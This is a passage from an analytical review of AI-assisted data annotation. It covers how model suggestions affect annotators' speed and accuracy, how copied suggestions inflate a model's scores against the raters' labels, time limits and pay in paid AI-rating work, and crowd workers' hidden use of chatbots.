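Model suggestions don't necessarily save time just because labels are slow to produce. The labels in Belcavello's study took the longest, but annotators accepted only 7% of the model's annotations unchanged. They deleted 20% and repaired most of the rest. If they had had to redo every rejected annotation from scratch, the model would have saved time only if checking an annotation took less than 7% of the time needed to make one manually. Being able to repair annotations probably kept the model from slowing people down.

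The accuracy of the suggestions therefore matters, as it did for the clinicians who lost more time on a wrong label than they saved on a right one. Belcavello and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Rehbein and colleagues on the same kind of task. Annotators were faster when they started from expert annotations with some errors added than when they worked by hand, but the effect of pre-filled annotations on time was not statistically significant.

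Workers in Schroeder's study took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, even though majorities of workers adopted over 80% of the suggested themes. Frequent corrections therefore can't explain the slowdown. This suggests that the extra time went to reading and comparing the suggestions and answering the rating question.

Subjective items might also take longer, since no fact in the text settles whether a suggested theme applies. Schroeder's and Overney's slowdowns fit this explanation. But Sahitaj's task was equally subjective (without help, all three annotators chose the same technique for only 8% of tweets), and its annotators reported the largest time saving. Practice may have inflated that saving, so it is weak evidence against the explanation, but subjectivity alone doesn't predict a slowdown.

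In both Sahitaj's and Belcavello's studies, the manual work came first, so practice could have made the later work with suggestions faster. If anything, Belcavello's small saving therefore overstates the benefit of suggestions. Most of Schroeder's workers labeled only about 20 quotations, so they had little time to learn when they could trust the suggestions. Someone who labels thousands might become faster, either by checking the suggestions more efficiently or by no longer checking them.

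### Why agreement can't stand in for accuracy

Raters' final labels often serve as the answer key for testing a model. If the raters saw that model's suggestions, the key contains some of its mistakes, and the model gets credit for them.

Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 items, and raters accept all 60 right suggestions and half of the 40 wrong ones. Scored against their labels, the model appears to be 80% accurate. If a tighter time limit makes the raters check less carefully and accept three quarters of the wrong suggestions, the same model appears to be 90% accurate.

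Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the majority labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

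The unassisted labels aren't necessarily right, because workers often disagreed about these themes and the suggestions may have corrected some oversights. But the higher score doesn't prove this, since copying the model's mistakes would raise it too. Workers also felt that they understood the task better with help, but they failed simple check questions about as often as without it.

The change in labels could also alter what a researcher concludes from the conversations. Without GPT-4's list, majorities of annotators found only 4 quotations in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data. With the list, majorities found 19, which made this one of the more common personal motives instead of the rarest.

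Agreement between annotators has the same weakness when they all see the same suggestions. In Sahitaj's second study, the share of tweets on which all three annotators chose the same technique rose from 8% to 48%. The researchers had hidden the model's overall choice for each tweet to keep the annotators' decisions independent, but they still showed its techniques for individual phrases. Among tweets with at least three marked phrases, the first phrase's technique matched the hidden choice 77% of the time. An annotator who copied the first suggestion would usually have agreed with the model and with anyone else who did the same.

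The annotators' majority choices closely matched the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. But where there was no majority, the researchers used a random model prediction in place of the human label. They had no independent answer key, so the higher agreement could reflect better labels, annotators copying the same suggestions, or both.

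### Tests against independent labels

Overney and colleagues compared beginners' labels with experts' and found that recommendations raised the beginners' F-score by 10% and their agreement with each other by 29%. The F-score gain is better evidence of quality than agreement alone because it is measured against the experts' labels. But the assisted beginners spent 49 seconds longer per passage, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Measuring how much would require an unassisted group that spent as long on each passage.

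Belcavello and colleagues report that pre-filled annotations in Rehbein's experiment improved overall quality against a reference set without significantly changing how long annotation took. Annotators made the same kinds of errors with and without the suggestions, so the suggestions didn't seem to distort their judgement. This differs from Schroeder's result, perhaps because trained annotators with detailed guidelines have firmer views than online workers choosing themes.

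Zhao and colleagues tested the model alone on 64 stories that two people had labeled independently. Its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the two people. The model agreed with them least on whether the speaker had mentioned where the story takes place (0.56, compared with 0.91 between the two people). These figures describe the suggestions before anyone corrected them, so they don't measure how many errors remained after the three-minute checks that produced the time saving.

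Yi (2026) measured accuracy after correction in *Double Triangle Annotation*, using a page from an 1887 directory of French doctors. Two people transcribed the page without a model to create the answer key. Two different models then transcribed it, and the software accepted every field on which they agreed. A person saw only the disagreements, with both versions and the original image. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer resolved the remaining conflicts.

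The four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After one round of human corrections, the error rates were 3.0% and 0.8%, and after the final review the rate was 0.3%. The two people corrected 18% and 26% of the 380 fields, and the reviewer another 4%. Yi did not time them, so the reduction in work can't be converted directly into hours. The final reviewer had also done one of the two earlier rounds of corrections, so the final review wasn't fully independent.

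This method saves effort by letting people skip most fields, whereas the other studies tested ways to annotate each item faster. Yi argues that seeing two conflicting versions also reduces anchoring, but did not compare this with seeing a single suggestion.

The main risk is errors in the fields that people don't review. On the test page, both models in one pair misread a line-break hyphen in the surname Taibout as a faded letter and produced "Taitbout", so the software accepted the error without human review. In the larger collection of 13,595 fields, people checked 60 of the automatically accepted ones and found no errors. With so few checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or more than 500 wrong fields.

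## Time limits in paid rating work

Labeling companies and their clients set the time limits for people who rate AI outputs for a living. Most public information about these limits comes from leaked documents and from the workers themselves.

### Three minutes to check an answer

The clearest documentation of time limits concerns Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that contractors had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They worked for suppliers such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned only $14 an hour. According to the workers, the answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, and raters needed no expertise in them.

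The rating guidelines suited a short time limit. Raters had to check answers for inaccurate or misleading content, but only using what they already knew or a quick web search. For judging helpfulness, they were told, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one sample answer, the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film counted as a minor error. A rater could therefore follow the guidelines exactly and leave most of an answer's claims unchecked.

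Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond. Google added that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone, and that ratings don't directly affect its models' output. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tasks involved judging it.

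### Average estimated times

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" (AET) for their tasks. More than half of this group said AETs were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week.

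These percentages may not hold for raters in general. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The union also has an interest in the result. The sample is small for an industry in which one supplier, GlobalLogic, employs about 1,400 raters for Google alone, according to The Nation (2025).

Several interviewees mentioned five minutes per task. A contractor who checks facts for Google through GlobalLogic said she had five minutes for each task and that her employer monitored her times closely. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by the labeling company Scale AI, described projects that averaged five minutes per task. Some of those tasks involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

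The difference between three minutes in 2023 and five minutes in 2025 doesn't show that limits have become more generous, because three minutes was the shortest deadline in the documents and the tasks may have been different. Workers mostly describe getting less time. One of the union's interviewees recalled a manager telling Google raters to get their times down or lose their jobs. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) relays reporting by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. Nearly all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous rater on a project for a leading AI lab said that the client had drastically cut the time per task soon after she started. None of these accounts gives the number of minutes allowed before and after a cut.

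An AET could also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose a supplier bases it on raters' recent times. Unhurried raters average eight minutes, but in each round everyone finishes 10% faster than the last average to look safe. After five rounds, the AET is 4.7 minutes, although the task hasn't changed. It isn't clear that any supplier calculates AETs this way. But one contractor told the union that raters don't know how their times compare with others', and that this uncertainty drives some of them to burn out.

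### What happens when time runs out

The effect of a limit depends partly on what happens when a rater exceeds it. A rater at the supplier Telus said that pay stops at the AET, so if he has five minutes to review a video and takes ten, he is paid for five. Another Telus worker reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, the ten-minute review would pay $1.17, or about $7 an hour.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with workers for Outlier and its competitors. At Outlier, a timer runs on the screen, and a worker who needs longer can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a worker who also runs out of this extra time gets nothing for the task. One worker said she spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two problems the system had flagged, but couldn't find the other before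 the time ran out, so she faced losing all her pay for the task.

Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. However, Outlier states in some of its job advertisements that lower rates may apply in "project overtime phases", which supports part of the workers' account.

On other projects, the tools give a task to someone else if the worker takes too long, as Salomons (2026) describes from his own work in *digital boss*, a personal blog post. He had previously managed staff and told them to check their work two or three times, and he thought the timers rewarded the opposite.

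When pay stops at the limit, a rater can still finish a careful check but isn't paid for the extra time. When the task expires at the limit, unfinished work earns nothing, so a rater with a minute left is better off submitting a doubtful answer than continuing to check. Workers in Haduong and Smith's spam task also earned nothing after the deadline, and they finished well before it, so raters may stop early when a task can expire.

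Tying pay to success within a time limit can affect labels. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving, and not being paid if they failed. A worker who is almost out of time has a reason to report a borderline response as misbehavior. It is unknown whether anyone did this.

According to AlgorithmWatch, a former contractor's lawsuit against Scale AI alleges that workers had too little time to complete tasks and weren't paid for overtime. Infobae reports that Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million but deny breaking the law. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the allegations are true, and the judge had not ruled on its final approval by 17 November 2026. A separate lawsuit alleges that the recruitment platform Mercor controlled experts' hours, monitored their screens and deducted time before paying them. Neither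 AlgorithmWatch nor Infobae gives a time per task from the filings.

### Comparing these limits with the experiments

Bowman and colleagues' reading experiment also had a five-minute limit, and the 60 seconds recommended for Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles is shorter than any limit that raters of text reported. But comparing time limits requires considering the task, since six seconds may be enough to draw a simple box around an object in an image, while five minutes is far too short for a long essay. Chandhiramowuli, in *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, interviewed an annotation manager in India who called six seconds the "industry standard" for drawing such a box.

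A better measure is the limit as a share of the time an unhurried person needs:

| Task | Time allowed | Unhurried time | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle, Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds (recommended) | 86 seconds | 70% |
| Story question, Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes | 17% to 33% |
| Video review, Telus worker's example | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
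| Three-hour video, watched in full | 5 minutes | 180 minutes | 3% |

The last two rows come from one worker's illustration, not a measurement. He said a video could last three hours. That is presumably an extreme case, and a rater may not need to watch the whole video to find a violation. The time an unhurried rater would need for the three-minute audits is unknown.

A rough calculation suggests that a three-minute limit could leave little time for checking. A rater who reads 250 words a minute would need 2 minutes and 24 seconds to read two 300-word answers, leaving 36 seconds for checking, or about one quick search. Raising the limit to five minutes, an increase of two thirds, would more than quadruple the checking time, to 2 minutes and 36 seconds. With a single 300-word answer, the three-minute limit would leave almost two minutes. A 1,500-word essay would take six minutes just to read.

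By this estimate, some paid tasks probably have tighter time limits than the puzzles, and others have looser limits than the story questions. Unlike people in experiments, paid raters may do the same kind of task for months. Practice could make a five-minute limit comfortable for them, though several interviewees complained that their tasks kept changing.

### Skipped tasks and missing accuracy data

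Most of the experiments required an answer to every question, whereas many paid raters can skip a task. Skipping may keep the labels they submit accurate, but it also changes which items get labels. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks need more time than the AET allows, and hurried raters get 60% of these right and 90% of the others. If they answer everything, they are right 84% of the time. If they skip the 20 long tasks, their accuracy rises to 90%, but the developer has no labels for the outputs that are hardest to check.

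If skipped tasks go back into the queue, they may end up with the raters most willing to rush them. Skipping may also have become harder. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content they weren't qualified to judge, but changed its policy in late 2024 to encourage them to rate the parts they understood.

None of these accounts includes accuracy measurements. Workers say short limits make their labels worse, which fits the experiments, but they can't compare their labels with correct ones. Suppliers could probably make that comparison. A Telus worker said his employer scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker reported a target of 97% accuracy. A supplier with both these scores and the timer logs could plot accuracy against time, though it would learn more by randomly assigning different AETs to the same kind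 of task.

The accounts contain even less about the effect of AI assistance. The nearest example comes from a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects. She told the union that since her team began using AI tools, its writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day dealing with clients' complaints about errors. Her team writes content rather than rating it, and her estimate doesn't account for the time the tools saved.

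### Raters who use chatbots on their own

Some workers use AI assistance that their employer hasn't offered. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how common this is in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries that ChatGPT wrote, and applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers.

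The classifier classified 21 of the summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written. With a threshold of 98% certainty, the number fell to 15 (33%). Keystroke logs, used as a check, showed no pasted text in five summaries, and the classifier labeled all five as human. The sample was small, so even at the stricter threshold the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

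A larger follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used Prolific, a platform for research participants. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model for the same task. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% among workers with no restrictions and 16% among those who were told not to use a model and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

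These figures are from ChatGPT's first year. By October 2026, a long-time worker was writing about the end of Mechanical Turk in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. That share is similar to the 2023 estimates, but it counts people who admitted using a model, while the earlier studies tried to detect use. Self-reports can be far too low. In the 2023 Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by the strictest checks said they had used a model.

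None of these studies varied the time limit or the pay, so they can't show whether either one leads workers to use chatbots. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that workers want to earn more, which is plausible. At their estimate of about four minutes per summary, the pay came to $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary after one minute would earn $60 an hour. Paying per item creates that incentive even without a time limit. A tight limit could add another, since a chatbot may be the only way to finish before the pay stops. Workers who complained about time limits described rushing, skipping tasks and losing money. They didn't mention using chatbots, but they would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

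The estimates may not apply to rating either. Summarising is slow for people and easy for a chatbot, while choosing the better of two answers takes one click and leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Raters who must justify their choice in writing are more like the workers in these studies.

Hidden chatbot use would also distort comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters. Suppose assistance adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, but 30% of the unassisted group secretly get the same benefit from a chatbot. That group's average rises by six points, so the measured gain is only 14. If a shorter time limit leads more of that group to use chatbots, the measured gain shrinks further, and assistance appears to help less under time pressure even if its real value hasn't changed.
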